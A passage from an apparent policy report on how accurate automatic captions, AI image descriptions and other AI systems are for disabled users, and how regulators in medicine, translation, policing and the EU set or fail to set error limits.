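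All the ASR captions came from one company, AppTek, and their two-second delay hardly varied, whereas real systems can slow down or lose their connection. With better software, viewers' ratings could rise or fall relative to the scores. The three scores would still not be neutral, because a neutral measure has to work for AppTek's captions too.

Finally, participants disagreed. For many clips, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points on the seven-point scale, which is more than the average drop in rating caused by an eight-second delay. Some of that disagreement was about things that accuracy scores don't measure. Nearly half the participants moved the captions from their default position, many of them to below the picture, and most changed the text size or line length. American televisions don't let viewers freely move captions, so viewers at home would have had to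 leave them where the broadcaster put them.

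## What disabled users report about automatic captions and AI descriptions

In a meeting, lecture or medical appointment, caption users have to answer questions, take notes or follow instructions based on what they read, unlike the people who rated television clips for Thompson and colleagues. Users value automatic captions in these settings because they are cheap and immediately available, but most still think human-written captions are better.

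### Used every day and rated "mostly accurate"

The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed 1,735 American adults who use AI, 1,070 of them disabled, between July and October 2025. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) presents the main findings. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) covers the 842 people who used automatic captions in more detail. Only 54 of them were deaf or hard of hearing, so percentages for that group are rough. More than half of the 54 used automatic captions every day, compared with a fifth of hearing users. Most used them for recorded videos (85 percent) and video meetings (70 percent), and many also captioned conversations, lectures and live events.

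In *EvolveCaptions*, Wu and Jain (2025) describe human captioning of meetings and classes as accurate but expensive and hard to scale, and speech recognition as cheap and quick. They review studies from classrooms, medical settings and workplaces that found captions improve understanding and help deaf people take part and act independently.

Among deaf and hard of hearing people in the AFB survey, 47 percent of those who used captions daily had to set them up or request them at least half the time, compared with 22 percent of those who used captions less often.

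Of all caption users in the survey, only 4 percent called automatic captions extremely accurate, while 53 percent called them mostly accurate and 42 percent somewhat accurate. Most respondents (64 percent) thought human captions were better, 22 percent thought the two were equally good, and 14 percent preferred the software. Television viewers at Gallaudet had rated automatic and broadcast captions about equally when both were on time. But the AFB's respondents were recalling past experience, much of it from meetings and online videos, where the sound is often worse than in a studio.

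Respondents blamed caption errors on accents, unusual voices, specialist vocabulary and background noise. One always had to edit YouTube's captions because the software didn't recognize the jargon and acronyms. Another used captions on video calls with a grandmother who is nearly deaf. The captions were less accurate when the grandmother's roommate had the television on or a nurse came in, and they often got the grandmother's words wrong, perhaps because of her age or her strong southern accent. Overlapping speakers, slang, strong emotion and distance from the microphone also reduce accuracy, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026).

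Some errors had serious results. One respondent wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog. Literally." Captions gave another person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. A third person's captions showed a colleague using a racial slur she hadn't used.

Thirteen of the 54 deaf and hard of hearing users (24 percent) said a mistake in automatic captions had harmed them, compared with 12 percent of hearing users with other disabilities and 4 percent of users without disabilities. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that deaf people rely on captions when more is at stake and are less able to check the words by listening. Deaf people also use captions more often, which gives errors more chances to cause harm. Even if the 54 had been a random sample, the true share could be between about 15 and 37 percent. Like complaints about television captions, the count also leaves out false captions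 that nobody noticed.

Stagetext's *Research shows 85% of deaf people say that the quality of subtitles* (2026) reports a survey of 94 deaf, deafened and hard of hearing people in the United Kingdom. To follow what people said, 63 percent needed captions as close to perfect as possible, and 51 percent disagreed that poor captions were better than nothing. The question about poor captions covered all captions, not just automatic ones. Still, if a venue offers bad automatic captions because it can't afford a captioner, half its deaf visitors may prefer no captions.

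In lectures, captions can be hard to use even when the words are right. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) reports on eight deaf and hard of hearing students who tried a prototype that displayed live captions through augmented reality. The students found the amount of text overwhelming, and five said that reading it took too long. One student missed words while switching between the captions and the lecturer's lips.

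### Speaking so that the software understands

In a video meeting, automatic captions also transcribe what deaf participants say aloud, and hearing colleagues may read the result. Wu and Jain interviewed 12 deaf and hard of hearing people who use spoken English. The interviewees described slowing down, over-articulating, rehearsing what they would say, moving to a quieter place, switching to another app, or giving up on speech and typing instead. One woman said that caption failures in work meetings made her "paranoid" about her pronunciation. An 85-year-old man had noticed that the software sometimes replaced his words with others that suited the context better.

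Respondents to the AFB survey made similar adjustments for voice assistants such as Siri. Silverman and colleagues report that deaf people, people with speech disabilities and people with accents had to repeat themselves or change how they spoke, and that some faked an accent.

An error rate doesn't reflect any of this work. If someone over-articulates for an hour and the transcript is nearly perfect, the software scores well even though the speaker is exhausted.

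### Whose speech the software gets wrong

For most speakers, automatic speech recognition has become very accurate. The best systems now have a word error rate of about 4.4 percent on a mixed set of public tests, compared with 20 to 30 percent in 2005, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. The best system gets about 2 percent of words wrong when people read aloud and 5 to 12 percent when they speak spontaneously.

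Automatic speech recognition (ASR) has long had much more trouble with deaf people's speech. *Feasibility of Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017) explains that people who can't hear their own voices may produce vowels, intonation and the length of sounds differently, and that developers have generally trained ASR on hearing people. In one early test that the paper cites, software that only had to recognise single digits got 13 percent wrong for deaf speakers whose speech was hard to understand and almost none wrong for hearing speakers.

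Wu and Jain also measured how often a speech recogniser made errors with deaf speakers, and tried to reduce those errors. Their 12 participants each read five scripts of about 600 words aloud. On the first script the median WER was 49.5 percent. During each of the first four readings, a hearing partner corrected the captions, and a program wrote short sentences containing the corrected words. The deaf speaker recorded these sentences, and the program retrained the recogniser on them before the next script. By the fifth script, after a median of about four and a half minutes of recordings, the median WER was 34.5 percent and every participant's rate had fallen. Wu and Jain used one of the smallest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, because they could retrain it in under a minute. A larger model would probably have started with fewer errors.

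People with dysarthria also have trouble with ASR. Their speech is slurred, slow or imprecise because of a condition such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 on 732 recorded phrases and sentences.

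| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | WER of the best system | WER of the worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7 percent | 31.6 percent |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8 percent | 68.8 percent |

The eight speakers wore headset microphones, so error rates would probably be higher in an ordinary room. With so few people in each group, one unusual voice can change the result. Among the four speakers with severe dysarthria, the average word error rate (WER) across all the systems ranged from 49 to 78 percent. One company's system for medical vocabulary made slightly more errors on moderate dysarthria than the company's general version. A hospital that buys the medical version to caption appointments may therefore get more accurate captions of the drug names doctors say, but no improvement for patients with dysarthria.

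Training on impaired speech reduces these errors considerably. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that, in that competition, an unmodified version of Whisper had a WER of about 17 percent for speakers with Parkinson's disease and for speakers with ALS. The five best teams averaged 10 percent for Parkinson's and 7 percent for ALS. For the next competition, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, roughly halved the official baseline's character error rate, from 15.3 to 7.8 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, which count wrong words. Accuracy improved most for the speakers whom an off-the-shelf recogniser transcribed worst. A version for live captions was almost as accurate, with a delay of about 0.9 seconds.

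Nguyen and colleagues also found that the system's error rate was 2.6 percent on sentences that had appeared in the training data, even when a new speaker read them, and 6.4 percent on new sentences. A buyer who tests the system with sentences from the training data would therefore see only about 40 percent of the errors that users will get.

Software can also adapt to a single voice. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a system for a man named Paulo, who can now hold a conversation without repeating himself after every sentence. In most earlier projects of this kind, large teams of researchers or developers designed the system, and disabled people only supplied recordings.

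Accent and dialect affect far more people. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that commercial ASR made more errors for Black Americans than for white Americans. Tests in 2022 and 2024 still showed uneven results for speakers of African American English. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) points out that this included Whisper, even though OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of speech.

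In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer systems had closed such gaps. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and in each set compared mainstream American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap narrowed significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had started to widen again by 2025. On one accent, a system Meta released in 2023 had a WER 65 points higher than the system before it.

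These gaps are worst cases, because Metzger and colleagues chose the accent with the most errors in each set. Several of the 16 systems are research models that cover hundreds of languages, and few broadcasters or employers would use them for English captions. But the paper's explanation probably applies to caption products too. Only 12 of 61 evaluations in the developers' own publications took accents into account, so a developer may not notice when an update makes a system worse at transcribing some speakers.

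Unequal error rates affect readers as well as speakers. When a lecturer has an unfamiliar accent, hearing students usually get used to it after a few minutes, but a deaf student who relies on the captions gets the software's errors all term.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

ASR can also hallucinate, writing fluent sentences that have no counterpart in the sound. The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The study classed 38 percent of these as harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), which recounts these findings, adds that the rate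 was higher for speakers who paused longer. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, so hallucinations were more common for people who are also less able to correct them.

The sentences Whisper invents can be both plausible and hurtful. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcribed conversations. In one, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much."

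Readers can tell that the software has failed when a caption is gibberish, such as "He's a buy you a bull asset", but an invented sentence gives no such sign. In a room, a deaf person may notice that nobody's lips moved, but they can't check for this on the telephone or when the speaker is off camera.

Invented sentences barely affect accuracy scores. Suppose the captions of a ten-minute talk contain 1,500 correct words and one invented ten-word sentence. The WER is 0.7 percent. If an evaluator marks the sentence as one serious error, the NER score is above 99.9, which counts as excellent.

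Later research has traced much of the invented text to silence and noise. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) played Whisper sounds that contained no speech. One version wrote text for 40.3 percent of them, often thanks or credits like those at the end of subtitles, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Because the same phrases recurred, the team compiled a list and deleted them from transcripts, which lowered the word error rate. This works well for stray credits but can't catch invented sentences that aren't on the list.

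Whisper isn't the only speech model that writes text when no one is speaking. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports tests on recordings of noise alone, in which four other recent models wrote text for 25 to 36 percent. A model that the researchers had trained to recognise uncertain sound did so for 4.5 percent, so developers can reduce the problem.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, looked for invented text in automatic transcripts of companies' calls with investors. They picked 3,611 short clips on which seven speech recognition systems disagreed most, and human annotators marked every word that had no basis in the audio. Depending on the system, 21 to 44 percent of transcripts contained such words. The team chose difficult clips, so these aren't everyday rates. Over half of the invented passages were among each system's ten most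 common phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay". But a language model rated more than a quarter of the passages, even for the better systems, as severe enough to change or contradict the meaning.

Short phrases can matter too. Six of the seven systems commonly inserted a "yes" that no one had said. An extra "yes" does no harm in a call with investors, but in a medical appointment it could look like the patient's answer to a question about allergies or consent.

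Software can't yet find these errors reliably. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper's output identified 59 percent of the transcripts that contained invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Two general-purpose language models did worse, even though they were given the correct transcripts. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better, but live captions have no correct transcript to check against.

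### The tube that said "chew 4 tablets"

Blind people who use AI to describe pictures and read print have a similar problem. Hanuschock and Silverman analysed the answers of 290 blind and low-vision people who use such tools. Of these, 93 percent used the tools to read text, about three quarters used them to identify things such as the contents of a can, and half used them every day.

One benefit of AI descriptions is privacy. If a tool didn't save or share the images, 60 percent of all description users, blind and sighted, would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive documents. If the images went to a technology company, only 17 percent of disabled users would choose AI.

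One respondent photographed a tube of skin ointment and asked for the directions. The AI answered, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." The respondent recognised the mistake because they knew the product was an ointment. If the medicine had been tablets, the same answer would have been believable and possibly dangerous. Another person used AI to help with tax forms that a screen reader couldn't handle. It gave false information that would have caused serious filing errors if they hadn't checked with a human.

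Mistakes in AI descriptions had harmed 61 of the blind and low-vision users (21 percent), compared with about 9 percent of sighted users. Blind people can't check a description by looking, but they also use the tools far more. Only 9 percent of sighted users had an image described every day.

Disabled people rated image descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled people did, but captions as less accurate. Silverman and colleagues conclude that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors, but the difference may have a simpler explanation in who was in each group. About two thirds of the disabled people who rated descriptions were blind or had low vision, so many of them couldn't compare the description with the picture. Nine tenths of the disabled people who rated captions could hear, so they could compare the text with the speech. The result doesn't show that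 deaf people are good at spotting false captions.

AI systems often don't tell blind users when they are guessing. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports research in which the systems got many tasks right but often answered without any sign of doubt when they had little evidence. Her example is a person holding two almost identical medicine boxes. A request for a better photograph would be more useful to that person than a confident answer. One blind respondent to the AFB survey asked for this kind of help, such as an instruction to move the camera left or right.

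### Who does the checking

Automatic captions save the cost of a human captioner, but they leave some unpaid work to the people who use them. The person whose AI tool misread the medicine tube now plans to confirm such information with a human every time, which means giving up some of the privacy and independence that make the tool attractive.

Colleagues can take over some of the work. In Wu and Jain's study, the hearing partners corrected or flagged an average of 72 words or phrases per session. Earlier research by Kuhn and colleagues, which Wu and Jain cite, found that untrained people could make live captions more accurate but that the work was demanding. Correcting captions also leaves a colleague with less attention for the meeting.

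Wu and Jain's deaf participants also had to record sentences to train the software, and one called this "tiring". They were willing to do it for work meetings with technical language, but less so for casual conversation. Most expected the effort to shrink as the software learned their voices. That is likely only if the software keeps what it has learned. Someone who changes jobs may have to start again if the new employer uses a different captioning product.

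Respondents to the AFB survey suggested moving some of the burden to the companies that sell the software. One wanted vendors to test their captions on people with different kinds of speech and publish the results, and wanted a ban on selling models with unequal error rates. Such tests would show whether a product fails on a strong southern accent before anyone relies on it, but they wouldn't reveal a wrong date in a particular caption. The court, clinic or employer is better placed than the caption user to prevent errors in dates, doses and amounts of money, because it knows the right figure and can send it in writing.

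## Accuracy rules that already apply to AI

Regulators outside captioning have also had to decide how often software may be wrong. Rules already cover some uses of AI in medicine, translation and policing, and a European Union rule covers many sectors. Only some of these rules set a numerical standard for accuracy.

### Minimum scores for an eye test

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* estimates that this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, affects a third of people with diabetes. Regular screening prevents most of the resulting blindness, but there are too few eye specialists and many patients never see one. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office and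 decides whether the patient should see a specialist. It was the first medical AI allowed to make its decision without a doctor's review.

The FDA relied on a trial whose protocol set minimum scores in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, had to exceed 85 percent, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5 percent. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the researchers enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics. A reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes, and the researchers treated its grades as correct.

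Nearly a quarter of the participants had the disease. For 1,000 similar patients, the scores mean the following.

| | Minimum | Result | Errors at the minimum | Errors at the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85 percent | 87.2 percent | 36 missed patients | 30 missed patients |
| Specificity | 82.5 percent | 90.7 percent | 133 needless referrals | 71 needless referrals |

The minimum is stricter for the more harmful error, because a missed patient may lose their sight, while a false alarm leads to a specialist appointment. The test passed on its average result, but the trial didn't establish that its true sensitivity was above 85 percent. Only 198 participants had the disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 91 percent. The software also couldn't use the photographs of about 4 percent of participants, a failure of completeness that neither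 score measures.

The FDA then created a category for software of this kind. The regulation, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, requires makers to measure sensitivity and specificity but sets no minimum for either. A newer product can get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

The maker of IDx-DR has used this route for its own updates. In 2021 the FDA cleared a new version with no new clinical data, based on software tests and a study showing that untrained operators could take good enough pictures (Innolitics' *K203629*). For the 2022 version, the company ran the software on images from the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7 percent and a specificity of 90.1 percent (Innolitics' *K213037*). Reusing the images allows a direct comparison with the old version. But developers who know the test images can tune their software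 to them, even unintentionally, and the published summary doesn't describe the data behind the new version. Speech recognition for people with impaired speech similarly made far fewer errors on sentences from its training data.

The 2018 results have therefore become the benchmark, and a new version only has to match them. Google researchers had already reported a sensitivity above 96 percent and a specificity above 93 percent in 2016, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. Those figures came from existing sets of images, which may have been easier to grade than photographs from a busy clinic. They don't prove that 85 percent is too low, but an equivalence test gives no one a reason to find out whether it is. The Croatian paper also notes that most studies of such software measure its accuracy, not whether fewer patients lose their sight.

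A product that fails its trial normally can't be sold. Once a product is on sale, the manufacturer rather than the doctor accepts contractual liability for the software's decisions, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This liability gives the company a financial reason to keep errors down even though the FDA doesn't rerun the trial.

### A translator checks the machine

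American health-care rules regulate machine translation without setting an error rate. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) in May of that year under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. For patients who speak little English, the rule lets hospitals and insurers use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Consent forms, discharge instructions and an insurer's refusal letter would all need a review.

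The requirement still stands. It was in the eCFR as of July 2026, and Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* advises health-care companies to follow it.

HHS based the requirement on a review of earlier research. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* quotes the review's conclusion that every study had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Those studies are older than today's translation systems, but HHS also gave a reason that is less likely to become outdated, which is that a wrong translation can have serious consequences. A patient who can't read the English original can't notice a wrong dose in the translation, just as a deaf viewer can't check a caption against the speech.

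Reviewing every critical text avoids many of the arguments about captions, such as how to count errors or choose a sample, and the rule doesn't become lenient as software improves. But hospitals don't have to record what their translators correct, so nobody learns how good the translations are or which kinds of text still need a review. Reviews may also become less careful as the software improves, because a translator who rarely finds a mistake may start to skim.

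The review may also come too late. HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, has told hospitals that the review should happen "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. A clinic might therefore give a patient unchecked instructions and correct them later. In an emergency that is probably better than giving the patient nothing, but the patient could take the wrong dose before the correction arrives.

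The rule also treats human and machine translation differently, because a qualified human translator's work doesn't need a second reader. When HHS decides whether a hospital has met its duty, it must give weight to how important the particular communication was to the patient. It can therefore treat a mistranslated dose more seriously than a mistranslated visiting hour, although each is a single error.

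### A match setting that the police control

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. The software gives each comparison a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the police have chosen, officers receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. The College of Policing, which writes guidance for forces in England and Wales, warns against pursuing recognition to the point where false alerts become unmanageable (*Key performance metrics*).

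The College of Policing says in its guidance that "operational experience to date" suggests false alerts should be no more than 0.1 percent of the people who pass the cameras in most situations. The figure reflects what police systems could achieve when the College wrote the guidance, not a judgement about how many innocent people the police may reasonably stop.

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses a much stricter setting and had good evidence for choosing one. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested its software for the National Physical Laboratory, the United Kingdom's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022, about 400 actors, extras and police cadets walked past the cameras at five real police operations in London and Cardiff. The researchers replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 faces, more than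 ten times the usual size, so that rare errors would show up. At the software's default threshold of 0.60, it recognised 89 percent of the participants on the watchlist. Seven participants triggered false alerts at that threshold, and none did at 0.64. At 0.58 and below, Black participants triggered significantly more false alerts than Asian or white ones. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher.

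The force has used 0.64 at every operation in its public record for 2026, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*. Between 6 January and 7 September, the record lists nearly 250 deployments, which scanned about four million faces and produced 2,400 alerts. The police confirmed that 13 of the alerts were wrong, or about one for every 300,000 faces. The College's limit of 0.1 percent would have allowed about 4,000 wrong alerts, so a force could make its system a hundred times worse and still comply. Canada's French caption standard has become outdated in the same way, though by much less.

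The record also lists nearly 40 alerts as true but unconfirmed, so the real number of mistakes may be slightly higher. Few public bodies publish their AI results in such detail. But the figures depend on the force's own account of each stop, and nobody outside the police checks the log against the video.

Facial recognition cameras can produce few false alerts and still not be worthwhile. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. By contrast, fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

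### Who gets the false alerts

Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false facial recognition alerts, eight of which were for Black people (BBC, *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

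That defence depends on who walked past the cameras. If a quarter of the passers-by were Black, chance alone would put eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about once in 2,400 times. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18 times. Black people make up about 14 percent of London's population, but a larger share in some of the places where the police use the cameras. Part of the imbalance may come from the watchlist, since a passer-by is more likely to be falsely matched if many people on the list resemble them.

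The National Physical Laboratory has tested a second product, Corsight Apollo 4, on the same video from 2022. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how the threshold affects both kinds of error. The figures below are for a watchlist of about 180,000 faces.

| Threshold | Watchlist members recognised | False alerts, all participants | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, white participants |
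|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8 percent | 1.20 percent | 5.02 percent | 0.12 percent |
| 50 | 91.7 percent | 0.52 percent | 2.67 percent | 0 |
| 55 | 89.3 percent | 0.17 percent | 0.83 percent | 0 |
| 60 | 86.7 percent | 0.05 percent | 0.33 percent | 0 |
| 63 | 83.1 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 63 removes the remaining false alerts, but the cameras then miss 17 percent of the people on the watchlist instead of 11 percent.

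The laboratory calls a setting unfair if the difference in false alert rates between groups is statistically significant and one group's rate exceeds the College's limit of 1 in 1,000. The false alert rate is proportional to the length of the watchlist, so the rate for Black women at a threshold of 50 would be 0.27 percent with 18,000 faces and 0.03 percent with 1,800. The laboratory judged the setting unfair with the longer list and fair with the shorter one. The police can therefore make a fair system unfair by adding names, even if the software stays the same. The Metropolitan Police's list grew from about 16,800 names in January 2026 to about 18,500 in September.

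Applying the limit to the worst-affected group avoids the problem with averages in the FCC's draft rule for captioned calls. The significance test is weaker. At a threshold of 55 there were only seven false alerts, from three participants, which is too few to show a significant difference between groups even if one exists, yet the laboratory classified the setting as fair. With 18,000 faces, Black women's rate at that setting would be 0.08 percent, just inside the limit, but the estimate is very uncertain.

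The test participants also differ from the people the police stop. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that the laboratory's data contains too few young people, although the technology has led to aggressive stops of schoolchildren. The laboratory tested only the software, not the officers who review each alert.

Another police tool, which officers use after a crime to search the Police National Database for the face in a photograph, showed a much larger imbalance in testing. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the laboratory's false positive rates as 5.5 percent for Black subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 0.04 percent for white subjects. A false positive here means that the search returned a candidate above the threshold when the database held no picture of the person. The Information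 Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

The choice of measure can hide this kind of error completely. When Mansfield tested the Metropolitan Police's own database search in 2022, it ranked the right person first every time, and he judged it fair because no group did worse. The search had no threshold, so it would also have listed candidates for someone who wasn't in the database, but the score didn't cover such cases.

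### What the law covers

In February 2024, facial recognition software running on cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother. Officers review every alert, but in this case they made the software's mistake worse by questioning him and threatening to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy in court. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court ruled in April that the policy was lawful. The question was whether it left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for, and the judges found its written criteria and approval process clear enough. They refused to consider expert reports on how well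 the technology worked, because those didn't bear on that question, and the claimants hadn't argued that the force had broken its statutory equality duty. The ruling therefore doesn't approve any error rate or any difference between ethnic groups. The claimants planned to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*).

A force that exceeds the College's 0.1 percent faces no automatic penalty, because the figure is only guidance. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law that would require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government has so far published only high-level proposals, not a bill, and its announcement includes no maximum rate of false alerts. The promised code of practice would be the obvious place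 to set one. If the code copies the College's figure, it will permit hundreds of times as many false alerts as London now has.

### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or marks exams, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must choose the accuracy measures and state the results in the instructions for use.

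The European rule resembles the FCC's best practices, under which each American captioning company chooses its own minimum accuracy, but it is stronger because the customer sees the figure. Two companies selling similar software could still use different measures, so buyers and regulators couldn't rank the products. In most cases the provider checks its own compliance, though independent bodies review some biometric systems and many medical devices. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

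Technical standards are meant to make the duty more precise. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them, and a company that follows the finished standards can presume it complies with the Act. The organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025. Even good standards will probably settle only how to measure and report accuracy. The same error limit can't suit both software that looks for tumours and software that sorts job applications, so someone still has to set one for each use.

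The EU postponed the duty, which was due to apply from August 2026, partly because work on the standards was slow. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, which gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major changes.

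### Accuracy claims as advertising

Consumer protection law already applies to AI, and it can hold sellers to the figures they advertise. accessiBe made a general promise of compliance, but two other companies advertised specific figures.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 Texas's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. For five years, whenever it advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to check its claims. It must also warn customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses.

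A rate that low is also very hard to prove, because a company would need to check several hundred thousand summaries against patients' records. The word "severe" gives the company room to leave errors out of the count. The settlement lets hospitals see what the percentage counts, which buyers of "99 percent accurate" captions often don't know, but it doesn't decide how many invented facts a hospital should accept in its summaries.

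Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or AI had written a text, and claimed it was 98 percent accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the company had developed the tool on academic writing and that the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on ordinary text. Under the final order, issued that August, Workado must have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC for several years.

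The 98 percent figure may have been close to the truth for the kind of writing on which the company developed the tool, but it misled people who used the tool on other kinds of text. Speech recognition has the same problem when a company tests it on clear studio speech and a customer uses it for a meeting of people with strong accents. A company can be punished under advertising law for not explaining this limit, but only if it advertises a figure. A competitor that promises nothing can sell an equally poor product without making a false claim.

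## How to set an error limit for AI in one sector

Advertising law holds a company only to the figures it publishes, so a sector that wants to limit AI errors must set its own limit. The main caption cases show what such a limit must specify and how earlier attempts went wrong.

| Case | Measure | Number | Who measures | Consequence of failure | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States television, since 2014 | Four quality duties | None | FCC staff, after complaints | Warnings and action plans, then possible fines | Viewers can't report false captions they don't notice |
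| Canadian English television, 2012–2016 | Word accuracy | 95 percent | The broadcaster | Breach of licence, on paper | Most programmes failed, and good paraphrase lost points |
| Canadian English television, since 2019 | NER score | 98 | Certified evaluators | Published results, extra duties for repeated failure | Broadcasters pick the programmes |
| British television, 2013–2015 | NER score, speed and delay | None binding | Broadcasters, with checks by a university | Publication | It ended after two years with the delay unchanged |
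| Australian television | Readable, accurate and comprehensible | None | ACMA, after a complaint | Breach finding, sometimes audits | Stations don't know where the limit lies |
| Harvard and MIT settlements | Equal to a commercial captioning company | None | Nobody; the public reports errors | Repair within 7 or 10 business days | Unreported errors remain |
| United States captioned calls, proposed in 2020 | Word error rate and delay | Left blank | The FCC or a joint testing body | Possibly no payment until captions pass | The FCC never adopted it |

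In all seven cases, someone can settle a dispute by comparing the captions with a recording, but only Canada enforces a number. None of the seven sets a separate limit on false statements or a minimum for any group of speakers or viewers.

The cases differ most in who looks for errors, and complaints and samples reveal different errors. Checking samples can catch false statements that viewers don't notice, but these barely affect an average score when thousands of other words are correct.

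### What to count

An error limit needs detailed rules for counting errors, because testers can disagree about what counts as one. The MITRE working group on captioned calls needed four pages of rules for word error rate alone. Under those rules, "Cathy" is acceptable for "Kathy", but "exam" for "examination" is an error, and an unusual spelling is correct if Google finds it more than a million times. Without such rules, a seller could count errors in whatever way meets a 99 percent accuracy limit.

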